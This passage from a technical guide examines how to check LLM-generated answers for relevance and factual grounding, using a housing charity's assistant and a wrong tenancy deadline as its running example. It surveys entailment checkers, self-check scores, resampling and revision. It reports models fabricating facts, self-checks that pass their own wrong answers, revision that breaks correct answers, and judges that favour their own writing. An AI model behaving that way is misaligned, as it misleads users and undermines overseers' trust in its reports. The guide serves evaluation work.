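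The human raters judged all 60 answers about anatomy and policy fully relevant, but the software gave nine of them less than full marks. A program that gave every answer full marks would have matched the raters perfectly. If the software had been used to flag any answer below full marks, its false alarm rate on those two documents would have been 15%, and there were no irrelevant answers for it to find. On *Alice*, the raters and the software each marked down a few answers, but they chose different ones, and their agreement was no better than chance (kappa = −0.07). All the questions were answerable and nearly all the answers were good, so the study gives almost no evidence about whether the method can find an irrelevant answer.

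A judge can also be too lenient. *The RAT* (2026) used GPT-4o mini, as Rehman and colleagues did, but asked it to judge directly whether answers succeeded, following a published framework for answer relevance. The model recognised most of the successful answers but also passed a substantial share of the failures. People rated 200 samples, and the researchers found that large numbers of the model's verdicts couldn't replace even a modest number of human ratings.

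A high correlation with human ratings can also mislead. Brabant compared scores from four toolkits with two people's ratings of answers to 96 questions. The two people's ratings had a correlation of 0.85, which gives a rough ceiling for any automated score. Some scores correlated strongly with the ratings, but Brabant warns that they might have been measuring something else. A score that reflected only how easy each question was would correlate with people's ratings, since easy questions tend to get better answers. It would be useless for checking outputs because it would score good and bad answers to the same question equally.

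Brabant's remedy is to include at least two systems, so that each question has more than one answer. The charity can easily build a similar test from its own records. It could take 100 answers its advisers consider good and add an irrelevant paragraph, such as the mortgage advice, to a copy of each. The share of altered copies that the check flags would be its catch rate for digressions, and the share of originals it flags would be its false alarm rate. Bedrock's relevance score would probably catch very few of the copies, because each still contains the original answer.

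## Checking facts against evidence

Leading models still make up facts they don't know, though some do it far more than others. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a 59% hallucination rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort on the testing firm's factual knowledge quiz. Gemini 4 Argon's rate on the same quiz is 4%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. So when Astra failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and a partial answer or none the other 41%.

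One model can give both more right answers and more wrong answers than another. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gave a wrong answer to 50% of the questions it didn't get right. It also gives each model a net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which was 48 for Opus 5.5 and 46 for Argon. These figures imply that Opus 5.5 got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, while Argon got about 48% right and 2% wrong. Artificial Analysis (2025) partly blames wrong answers on tests that reward right answers without penalising wrong ones, which encourages developers to train models to attempt every question.

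The charity's assistant doesn't have to rely on memory, because the wrapper puts the guidance in the prompt. But models also add things that a supplied text doesn't support. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures how often models do this when summarising documents. In its October 2026 results, hallucination rates for the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. Argon's rate was 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro. So a model that rarely guesses from memory can still misstate the guidance in its prompt, for example by changing three months to six.

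### Testing the draft claim by claim

Suppose the useful part of the tenant's draft reads: "You can take this to the free dispute service. You have six months to apply, and you should keep copies of your letters." Most methods for checking it use some version of these steps:

1. Split the answer into claims, which are short statements that can each be true or false.
2. Find evidence for each claim. Here the wrapper already has the guidance passage. Other systems search a document store or the web.
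3. Test whether the evidence entails the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into a decision about the whole answer.

| Claim | What the passage says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| There is a free dispute service. | There is a free dispute service. | Supported |
| Tenants have six months to apply to it. | Tenants have three months. | Contradicted |
| Tenants should keep copies of their letters. | Nothing about letters | Not mentioned |

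The owner must decide how to combine these verdicts. Averaging them is risky, because an answer with nine correct claims and the wrong deadline would score 90%. A strict rule that fails any answer with an unsupported claim would also block one whose only unsupported claim was the sensible advice about letters. The charity could instead block answers that contradict the guidance and add a warning to those that go beyond it.

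### Lost context, missing passages and bad sources

Splitting an answer into claims can change what a sentence means. "You have six months to apply" doesn't name the service, so if the charity's store also has a page on a different scheme with a six-month limit, the checker might find support there. Conditions are even easier to lose. "If your landlord registered the deposit, the service can order its return" might become "The service can order the return of deposits", which is false for some tenants. A model can rewrite each claim to make sense alone, but this step can also introduce mistakes.

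Checking an answer whole causes a different problem, because the checker can miss a single wrong detail. Hobbs and Hinson tested their product, GauntletScore, which breaks a claim into parts and has up to three models check them. On a set of news article summaries, it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported ones, while one of its models, judging each summary whole, caught 21. The errors that only GauntletScore caught were mostly a single wrong detail, such as a time or quantity, in an otherwise accurate text. The tenant's draft has the same kind of error.

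But splitting claims can make a checker too strict. GauntletScore accepted 71% of the Wikipedia claims that the source supported, while the same model judging whole claims accepted 88%. Many of the wrongly rejected claims were fair paraphrases or lacked some trivial detail, according to AI agents that read a sample of the errors.

If the search step fails, even a perfect entailment test gives the wrong result. A draft with the correct three-month deadline would look unsupported if the wrapper had retrieved only the charity's page for landlords. The owner might then blame the checker for a false alarm caused by the search.

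The source itself may be wrong. If the deadline had changed to two months last week and the charity hadn't updated its guidance, the check would pass "three months" and block "two months". Tests of these checkers don't measure this kind of error, because they treat the supplied document as correct.

True statements also count as faults if the document doesn't support them. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) explains that LLM-AggreFact, the main public test, labels such claims unsupported. This rule is reasonable for a charity that wants its assistant to stick to approved advice. It's less suitable for an assistant that should also use general knowledge, because a checker with a high catch rate would then flag many useful statements.

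### Small models trained to test entailment

*MiniCheck* (2024) showed that a small model could do the entailment step about as well as GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, at a four-hundredth of the cost. The best version of the small model had 770 million parameters. The researchers had GPT-4 write realistic factual errors. They used these errors to train the small model to check every fact in a claim, including facts that depend on several sentences of the source.

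The cost of checking mattered because one answer can contain many claims. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* (2024), checking an answer with GPT-4 could easily cost more than ten times as much as writing it.

The MiniCheck researchers also assembled LLM-AggreFact, which now combines 11 sets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: the share of unsupported claims that a checker catches and the share of supported claims that it passes. In terms of catch rate c and false alarm rate f,

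balanced accuracy = (c + (1 − f)) / 2.

A checker that flags everything has c = 1 and f = 1, so it scores 50%, the same as one that flags nothing or flags at random. The final score is the average over the 11 sets.

Later models have improved on MiniCheck only slightly. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trained a model with one billion parameters to reason before giving its verdict, and it narrowly beat a version of MiniCheck seven times its size. The same small model scored 57.5%, not far above chance, when trained only on the verdicts. Another successor, FactCG, uses harder training examples that require several steps of reasoning across a document, according to *InFi-Check* (2026).

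In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which pick an answer from a fixed list, with a probability, instead of writing text. Decision models held the top five places on the leaderboard in November 2026. The table lists their scores and those of older checkers, using figures from Hobbs and Hinson and from *ThinknCheck*.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4, prompted | 75.3% |
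| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 77.4% |
| ThinknCheck, 1 billion | 78.1% |
| Jev 1.13.0, a decision model | 78.7% |
| Clef, a decision model | 79.0% |
| nimble-v4-max, a decision model | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore, three models combined | 79.5% |

The differences between the top five decision models' scores are too small to matter. Hobbs and Hinson calculated a 95% interval of 78.5% to 80.5% for GauntletScore, which they sell, and the published averages of all five models fall inside it. The labels are also public, so any of the newer models may have been trained on them.

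Scores differ widely between the sets that make up the average. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports MiniCheck's score on each one. On RAGTruth, which is particularly relevant to assistants that answer from retrieved passages, MiniCheck scored 84.0% and nimble-v4-max now scores 90.5%. On ExpertQA, they score 59.2% and 60.4%, and every leading system scores close to 60%. The charity's results could be near either end of this range.

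A checker can also do much worse on an unfamiliar subject. MiniCheck's larger version scored 50.0% on a set of scientific claims, which is no better than chance, and ThinknCheck scored 64.7%. *FISCAL* (2025) found that the same version of MiniCheck judged between 59% and 72% of claims correctly on three sets of financial claims. Further training on artificial financial examples raised its accuracy on all three sets, to between 63% and 87%. Housing advice has its own vocabulary, so a checker's leaderboard score may not apply to the charity's answers.

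Price is a better reason than accuracy to choose one decision model over another. In its own tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of a million decisions at $68 for a model called Decider and $859 for Clef. Decider scores 78.7% on LLM-AggreFact, only 0.3 points below Clef.

### What 80% accuracy means for whole answers

Checkers with similar balanced accuracy can make very different mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson compared GauntletScore with each of its three models, which they haven't named, on a sample of 2,992 claims.

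| Checker | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decision model A | 67.8% | 10.5% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 66.6% | 11.0% | 77.8% |
| General-purpose frontier model | 79.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 77.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |

The frontier model caught many more unsupported claims than the decision models, but it also wrongly flagged about twice as many sound ones. The last column alone does not show this difference.

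False alarms matter more when faults are rare. In RAGTruth, about 8% of the 16,371 claims are unsupported. GauntletScore caught 91% of these but also flagged 15% of the supported claims, so about 34% of the claims it flagged were unsupported (its precision). Decision model A caught 79% and wrongly flagged 7%, for a precision of about 48%, although its balanced accuracy was two points lower than GauntletScore's.

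They also add up over a whole answer. If a wrapper blocks any answer with a flagged claim, and a sound answer has n claims, then

chance of wrongly blocking it = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

With decision model A's false alarm rate of 7.3% on RAGTruth, a sound answer with ten claims would have a 53% chance of being blocked. With GauntletScore's rate of 15.1%, the chance would be 81%. The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, but they probably cluster in answers that paraphrase heavily, which would spare some other answers. Even so, the strict rule needs a checker with a much lower false alarm rate than either, or a higher threshold that lets more faults through.

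A simple comparison of numbers can catch the error in the tenant's deadline, where the draft has six and the passage has three, but it can also reject claims that the source supports. When a rule of this kind in GauntletScore decided the verdict, it correctly rejected 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. A claim can give a number in a different form from its source, such as "a quarter of a year" for "three months", and a text can contain several numbers that refer to different things. A checker therefore has to understand the sentences to work out which numbers belong together.

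### Marking the unsupported words

Token-level detectors skip the splitting step. They read the source, the question and the answer together and label each token of the answer as supported or not. The open-source project vLLM introduced one such system, HaluGate, in December 2025. It uses three small models:

1. A classifier reads the user's question and decides whether it calls for facts. A request for a poem, for instance, gets no further checks. This takes about 12 milliseconds.
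2. If the question is factual, a detector labels the answer's tokens and joins neighbouring unsupported tokens into a passage. For the tenant's draft, it should mark "six months" or just "six".
3. An entailment model compares each marked passage with the source. It can dismiss the alarm, report that the source doesn't mention the point, or report a contradiction, which gets the highest severity.

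The whole process typically adds 76 milliseconds, or up to 162 in the slowest cases that vLLM reports. That is much faster than using GPT-4 as a judge, which vLLM says takes two to five seconds, and HaluGate doesn't need a graphics processor. Detection time rises with the length of the source, from about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens to 365 for 16,000, so the charity should send the relevant passage rather than its whole handbook.

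HaluGate trades accuracy for speed. The detector alone has an F1 of 59%. According to vLLM, this means it misses nearly half of the unsupported text, and about a third of its alarms are false. The entailment model should remove some of the false alarms, but it can't recover anything the detector missed because it examines only what the detector marked. vLLM doesn't report how much unsupported text the three models catch together, but by this reasoning it can't be much more than half.

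The system takes its evidence from tools that the generator has called, such as a database search. Without this evidence, it can't check the answer, so it labels a factual reply "unverified". The owner chooses whether the system responds to a detected error by warning the user, adding a note to the accompanying data, blocking the answer or only logging the error.

Microsoft's ready-made alternative, Azure groundedness detection, compares an answer with supplied sources, much as Bedrock's grounding score does. In late 2025, Microsoft still classed it as a preview and supported only English. One call can include up to 55,000 characters of source text, but the answer and question are limited to 7,500. The question must contain at least three words, so a tenant's "Deposit deadline?" would have to be lengthened first. Microsoft's overview gives no catch rate or false alarm rate, so the charity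 would have to measure both on its own answers.

### Asking a large model to compare the texts

A large model can do the comparison when prompted, without special training. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* gives a template that labels the retrieved text "evidence" and the answer a "hypothesis". The model must reply yes or no on whether the evidence entails the hypothesis, without using outside knowledge. The software converts the reply to a score between 0 and 1 and blocks the answer if the score is below 0.5.

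This check gives one verdict for the whole answer, so it may miss a single wrong deadline among correct statements. The charity could instead check each claim with a separate model call. It would also have to switch the check on for each kind of message that needs it, because NVIDIA's software runs it only when a setting called "check_facts" is true. If a developer added a new type of question and forgot the setting, users would get unchecked answers to it. NVIDIA also has a check for answers with no source documents, which compares several answers from the same model, but their agreement isn't evidence from outside the model.

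A large model doesn't necessarily judge more accurately than a cheap one. Do Rosario and Atef, who work at the chatbot company CustomGPT.ai, gave GPT-6 Astra and the decision model Jev the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Astra's balanced accuracy was 73.8% and Jev's was 73.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The claims came from a different part of the test than the leaderboard's, so both scores are lower and can't be compared with those in the earlier table.

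Astra caught 86% of the 198 unsupported claims and Jev caught 77%, a difference of 18 claims. But Astra also wrongly flagged about 25 more of the 297 supported claims than Jev did. For the charity, Astra's extra catches may be worth the false alarms, because a wrong deadline can cost a tenant £900.

Astra may not be worth its higher price. It cost $8.93 per thousand claims, while Jev cost about 5 cents. If each of the charity's 10,000 answers contained eight claims, checking them all would cost about $714 with Astra and $4 with Jev. Running Astra at its high effort setting didn't help much. It raised the cost to $10.70 per thousand claims and the catch rate to 87%. However, the prompt called for only a verdict. Do Rosario and Atef didn't test one that invited Astra to reason first, which might have done better.

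Do Rosario and Atef also tried a compromise in which Jev checked every claim and Astra rechecked those where Jev's confidence was lower. This cost $2.92 per thousand claims and matched Astra's balanced accuracy, but it caught only 81% of the unsupported claims. Sending Astra a similar share of claims chosen at random worked just as well, so Jev's confidence was a poor guide to which of its verdicts needed rechecking.

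### Searching for the evidence

All these checks assume that somebody has supplied the right document. Without one, the checker has to find its own evidence. The usual way to do this comes from two research methods, though both were designed to evaluate models, not to screen live answers.

Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to evaluate biographies that models had written from memory. The method splits a biography into short facts, compares each with Wikipedia and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. A model can get a high score by writing very little, since three supported facts score higher than forty facts with two errors. The method also can't confirm anything that Wikipedia leaves out.

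SAFE, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. A language model splits the answer into individual facts, rewrites each one to make sense alone and discards any that are irrelevant to the question. It then writes search queries for each remaining fact, reads the results and decides whether they support it. For the tenant's draft, it would need to turn "You have six months to apply" into something like "Tenants in England have six months to apply to a deposit dispute service" before searching. If it guessed the wrong country, it could find an official page with a different deadline.

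Search remains a weak point even with newer models. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models that relied on memory had macro F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Macro F1 averages performance over all the possible ratings, and a perfect score is 1. Models with reasoning and web search also did poorly, but models did better when given carefully selected evidence.

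The task was harder than the charity's, because the models had to choose between fine grades of accuracy instead of answering yes or no. But the result supports using the charity's own guidance as evidence before searching the open web. A search for deposit deadlines would return pages from law firms, forum posts and out-of-date news stories, and the checker would have to decide which to trust.

Long research reports are also hard to check, since a claim may depend on several sources. *DeepFact* (2026) introduced a benchmark for this task and a checker that judged 83.4% of claims correctly. The best earlier checker designed for such research scored 69.1%, and the best traditional fact-checker scored 58.5%. Good results on short passages evidently don't carry over to long reports.

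Experts labelled the benchmark's claims less reliably when they labelled each one once than when they reviewed the labels over several rounds, after which their accuracy reached 90.9%. An owner who builds a test set should therefore have somebody review the cases where the checker and the labels disagree, because the checker will sometimes be right.

### Turning guidance into logical rules

Some of the charity's guidance consists of rules about dates, amounts and eligibility. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks are designed for such rules. They use a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, whereas the other checkers estimate how likely a text is to support a claim.

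The service extracts variables and rules from the charity's guidance, and together these form the charity's policy. The policy might have a variable m for the number of months since the tenancy ended and a variable a for whether the tenant can apply. Its rule would be that a is true exactly when m is 3 or less.

If the tenant moved out five months ago and the draft says it isn't too late to apply, the language model that translates the draft should record m = 5 and a = true. The solver can then test the rules and facts twice, once with the claim and once with its opposite.

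| Facts | Claim | Can the claim be true? | Can its opposite be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 5 | The tenant can apply. | No | Yes | Contradicts the rules |
| m = 2 | The tenant can apply. | Yes | No | Follows from the rules |
| m = 2 | The tenant will recover the £900. | Yes | Yes | The rules don't settle it |

To express the last claim, the policy would need another variable for the outcome of the dispute. The solver can neither prove nor refute the claim without a rule connecting that outcome to the other variables.

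This method has an advantage when several rules interact. If the guidance gave an extra month to tenants who had been in hospital, the solver would apply both the general deadline and the exception correctly every time. A checker that looks for one supporting sentence could easily miss the exception or apply it to everyone.

The proof shows only that the verdict follows from the formal rules and the translated claims. The verdict is certain if the rules and claims were translated correctly, but the proof does not guarantee either translation.

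The first risk is a mistake in turning the guidance into rules. The service might write "less than 3" where the charity meant "3 or less", and every tenant in the last days of the period would get the wrong verdict. Staff can find such mistakes by reading the rules and testing cases on either side of the deadline. They need to do this only when the policy changes, so careful review is practical.

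The translation of each answer is harder to supervise, because it happens while the tenant is waiting. For example, a draft might say, "You can apply up to three months after your landlord refuses to pay," but the policy counts from the end of the tenancy. If the translation omits this difference and records three months in m, the solver will correctly prove that m = 3 allows an application. The tenant could still miss the deadline, since the landlord may have refused weeks after the tenancy ended.

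A charity that used this service should therefore collect a sample of answers and have somebody compare each one with its translation. The sample should include deadlines worded in different ways, exceptions, and dates counted from different events. It should also include deliberately wrong answers written by staff, because a translator that changes "after your landlord refuses" to "after the tenancy ended" will make some of them look right.

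## Asking the same model to check its own answer

The easiest verifier to set up is the model that wrote the draft. The charity already has an account with the provider, so its wrapper can send the draft back in a second call and ask whether it contains mistakes. How well this works depends largely on the kind of mistake. If the model would usually write "three months" but slipped once and wrote "six months", a second call has a good chance of catching the error. If its training makes "six months" look correct, it will probably approve the draft.

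### What a verifier call contains

The verifier has only its training and whatever the wrapper puts in the new call. For the deposit question, the call and the code around it might have these parts:

| Part | What the charity might use |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether this draft can go to the tenant. |
| Question | The tenant's message |
| Source | The guidance passage on tenancy disputes |
| Answer | The draft |
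| Rubric | Fail the draft if any deadline, amount or condition differs from the guidance. |
| Output format | Quote the sentence at fault, if any, then write PASS or FAIL on the last line. |
| Rule for unreadable replies | If the last line is neither PASS nor FAIL, repeat the call once, then send the draft to an adviser. |

The last part is for the charity's own software, and the model never sees it.

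NVIDIA publishes a longer template than the one-question version described earlier. With it, the model checks a reply against a moderation policy with six conditions. The reply must be helpful, polite and non-controversial, and it must answer the user's input. The other four conditions rule out explicit content, abusive or offensive language, racially insensitive content, and harmful, sensitive or personal information. The template ends with the user's message, the reply, and a yes-or-no question about whether to block the reply.

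This template has no place for a source, so the model would have to rely on memory to catch the wrong deadline. A single verdict covers all six conditions, so the charity wouldn't know which one a blocked draft had broken. Some of the conditions also don't suit housing advice. A tenant's letter to her landlord needs her name and address, but a strict reading of the rule on personal information would block it. NVIDIA offers its templates as a starting point and tells developers to test and adapt them.

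As with Granite Guardian's criteria, the developer has to check what "yes" means. In this template "yes" blocks the reply, but in NVIDIA's template for comparing an answer with evidence it passes the answer, so a developer who adapts one into the other has to reverse the test. Even a correct test can block a good answer if the verifier replies "Yes, this answer is fine", because that sentence starts with the blocking word. The labels PASS and FAIL are harder to confuse than "yes" and "no".

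Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before answering. These steps count towards the output limit, so the models are more likely to reach it before giving a verdict. NVIDIA's software sets the limit at 1,024 tokens by default, and its example for reasoning models raises it to 2,048.

### Asking for a verdict

A bare yes or no gives the charity no threshold to adjust. If the provider returns token probabilities, the wrapper can calculate a score called P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. It shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. If these are t and f, then

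P(True) = t / (t + f).

Granite Guardian's bias score uses the same arithmetic, but IBM trained that model to be a checker, whereas P(True) can come from any model.

Researchers usually judge such a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that always ranks right answers above wrong ones has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means the model tends to be more confident in its wrong answers.

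Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested P(True) on five small open models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, using two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge has difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions. Phalod compared P(True) with two confidence scores that need no second call. Both measure the probability the model gave its chosen option relative to the others. One averages the log probabilities of the option's tokens, and the other adds them up.

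| Model and test | AUROC, average | AUROC, sum | AUROC, self-check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Qwen 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek distilled 8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| DeepSeek distilled 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

The second call was worth making for Qwen on the science questions. In the half of its answers with the highest self-check scores, 12% were wrong, compared with 15% in the half with the highest sums and 36% in the half with the highest averages. On TruthfulQA, the self-check beat the average but not the sum, which doesn't need a second call. Phalod suggests that a model may detect weak reasoning more easily than a fluent misconception, though the experiment doesn't prove it.

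The DeepSeek model's self-check was no better than guessing on TruthfulQA and slightly worse than guessing on ARC-Challenge. The test may have suited the model badly, because DeepSeek trained it to reason before answering and Phalod took each verdict from a single token. The model also answered only 28% of the ARC-Challenge science questions correctly, little better than chance when most have four options.

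A larger model doesn't necessarily give a better P(True). Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, compared models from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 up to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 gave roughly twice as many correct answers as Ministral. Its AUROC was higher on TruthfulQA (0.71 against 0.57), but lower on a set of academic questions (0.62 against 0.67) and on medical entrance exams (0.64 against 0.65). At an AUROC of 0.65, if you pair a wrong answer with a right one, the wrong one gets the higher score about a third of the time. They usually got a better signal by having the model write four answers and then adding "None of the above" to the options. The more probable the model rated that option, the less they trusted its answer.

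GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, doesn't reason before it answers. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) cites earlier research in which reasoning models often gave more reliable confidence scores on problems that need reasoning. Results were mixed on factual knowledge, which is what the question about the tenant's deadline requires.

If the provider doesn't return token probabilities, the wrapper can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 frontier models on 200 unpublished questions, some of them unanswerable. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The most accurate model did not have the most reliable confidence. Several models scored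 worse than they would have by guessing and reporting the true odds that a guess was right.

Smaller models' stated confidence can be almost useless for telling whether their judgments are right. Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, asked 13 models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to choose the better of two of their own answers and state how sure they were. On average, confidence was only half a percentage point higher for right choices than for wrong ones. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and test, it was higher for the wrong ones. Three other language models supplied the reference verdicts, so some choices counted as wrong may have been right.

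Plain yes-or-no verdicts tend to be too lenient. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions from memory and then judged each answer. It confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, which gives a catch rate of 32% and a false alarm rate of 2%. At the same rates, a check on the charity's 10,000 answers would flag 96 of the 300 faulty ones and 194 sound ones. The other 204 faulty answers would reach tenants.

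*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found a similar pattern in ten AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. When an agent's own check reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time, but the agents missed many errors. The charity could therefore take a reported error seriously but treat a pass as weak evidence that the answer is correct.

### Sampling again and comparing

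If the generator made up the six-month deadline, it may make up a different one next time. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, therefore has the wrapper send the original prompt several more times and compare the new answers with the draft. In one version, a model checks each sentence of the draft against each new answer. The sentence's score is the share of new answers that don't support it. If four of five new answers give a deadline of three months and the fifth gives six, "You have six months to apply" scores 0.8.

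This works only if the generator chooses its tokens with some randomness. If it always took the most probable token, every new answer would be nearly the same as the draft, whether the draft was right or wrong.

NVIDIA's variation requests two extra answers by default, puts them in a prompt as context and asks the model whether the draft agrees with them. If the draft doesn't agree, the wrapper can replace it with "I don't know the answer to that" or deliver it with a warning that it may be inaccurate. NVIDIA suggests the check for questions about people, where models are more likely to invent details. Like NVIDIA's evidence check, this check gives only one verdict for the whole answer.

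This check catches occasional mistakes more reliably than ones the model makes often. Suppose the generator writes the wrong deadline, "six months", with probability q each time it answers the question, and a draft passes only if both extra answers agree with it. A draft with that mistake then passes with probability q². If the model makes the mistake 20% of the time, 4% of the wrong drafts pass. If it makes the mistake 90% of the time, 81% pass. The check also rejects a correct draft when either extra answer is wrong. If the model gives the right deadline 90% of the time, the check rejects 19% of its correct drafts.

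Semantic entropy turns the amount of disagreement into a number. The software groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same cluster if each entails the other, so "three months" and "a quarter of a year" count as one meaning. If p is the share of answers in a cluster, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over all the clusters. Here is the calculation for ten answers about the deadline:

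| Meaning | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three months | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Six months | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| No deadline | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30. If the entropy is above the wrapper's threshold, the wrapper flags the draft.

The formula uses only the sizes of the clusters, not what the answers say. If seven answers gave six months and two gave three, the entropy would still be 0.80. If all ten gave six months, it would be 0, the same as for ten correct answers. This could easily happen if the wrapper's search retrieved a page about another scheme with a six-month limit, since all ten answers would come from the same prompt.

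Unanimous answers can be common. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) collected ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one cluster when grouped by shared wording. Grouping by embeddings put the figure at 79%. Semantic entropy is zero for all of those questions, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Raising the temperature to 1.5 only reduced the 40% to 38%.

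Part of the cause is the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Ten answers from the raw version of Qwen3-14B formed a single cluster for 1.0% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the assistant version. But the assistant versions of two other small models, from Meta and Mistral, had rates of only 5.5% and 1.0%. An owner can test its own model by sampling ten answers to each of a hundred typical questions. If the answers nearly always agree, including on questions the model gets wrong, the extra samples aren't worth paying for.

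### Asking for criticism and a new draft

The wrapper can also ask the model to criticise the draft and then rewrite it. Early results were disappointing, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when they revised it without outside feedback. Some successes that other researchers had reported depended on access to the correct answers, which a live wrapper doesn't have.

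Stav and colleagues tried revision on more recent models and found that it helped on average. The gains were largest on logic puzzles in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long formula, a task that is hard to solve but easy to check. The table compares these puzzles with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each figure is a share of all questions.

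| Model and task | Right at first | Right after revision | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, logic puzzles | 78.6% | 92.7% | 14.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

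Gemini's gain of about one point on Humanity's Last Exam conceals a lot of damage, since revision spoiled more than a quarter of the answers it had got right. That matters more for the charity than for an exam candidate, because most of the charity's drafts are sound to begin with. If p is the share of faulty drafts, r the share of those that revision repairs and d the share of sound drafts that it spoils, revision helps only if

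p × r > (1 − p) × d.

When 3% of drafts are faulty and revision repairs half of them, it fixes 150 of the charity's 10,000 answers. Revision does more harm than good if it spoils more than 150 of the 9,700 sound answers, or about 1.5%. Asking a model to find faults may itself encourage unnecessary changes. In a word game where players give one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower.

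Even when a model is right to change an answer, the new answer may also be wrong. In Kumaran and colleagues' test, Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had recognised as wrong, but only between 28% and 40% of changed wrong answers became right. Revision raised its overall accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. The command-line agents repaired about half of the errors they had detected. The charity would be safer asking for a rewrite only after a check has found a specific fault, and then checking the new draft.

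Reasoning models can also correct themselves while they are still writing. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, keeping the rest of the text the same. Tsui then compared how often the model reached the right answer anyway:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own reply / success rate with the error in the user's message).

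A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%. For reasoning models, the blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning the model recovered slightly more often from errors in its own reply than from those in the user's message.

Tsui traces the difference to training data. Ordinary assistants learn mostly from answers that contain no corrections, while reasoning models learn from long texts full of phrases like "Wait" and "Hold on". Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the ordinary models' blind spot by 89%. This also helps explain why a separate round of revision helped Gemini so little, since a reasoning model may already have made the corrections it could.

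The 64.5% applies to planted errors, many of them easy to spot. Tsui also took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A wrapper should still send the draft in a new request as text to review, because that costs no more than asking the model to recheck its last reply. But the model will probably still miss most of the errors it missed the first time.

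### Whether a model favours its own answers

Some researchers also worry that a model judge prefers its own writing. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found a link between how well models recognised their own news summaries and how strongly they preferred them.

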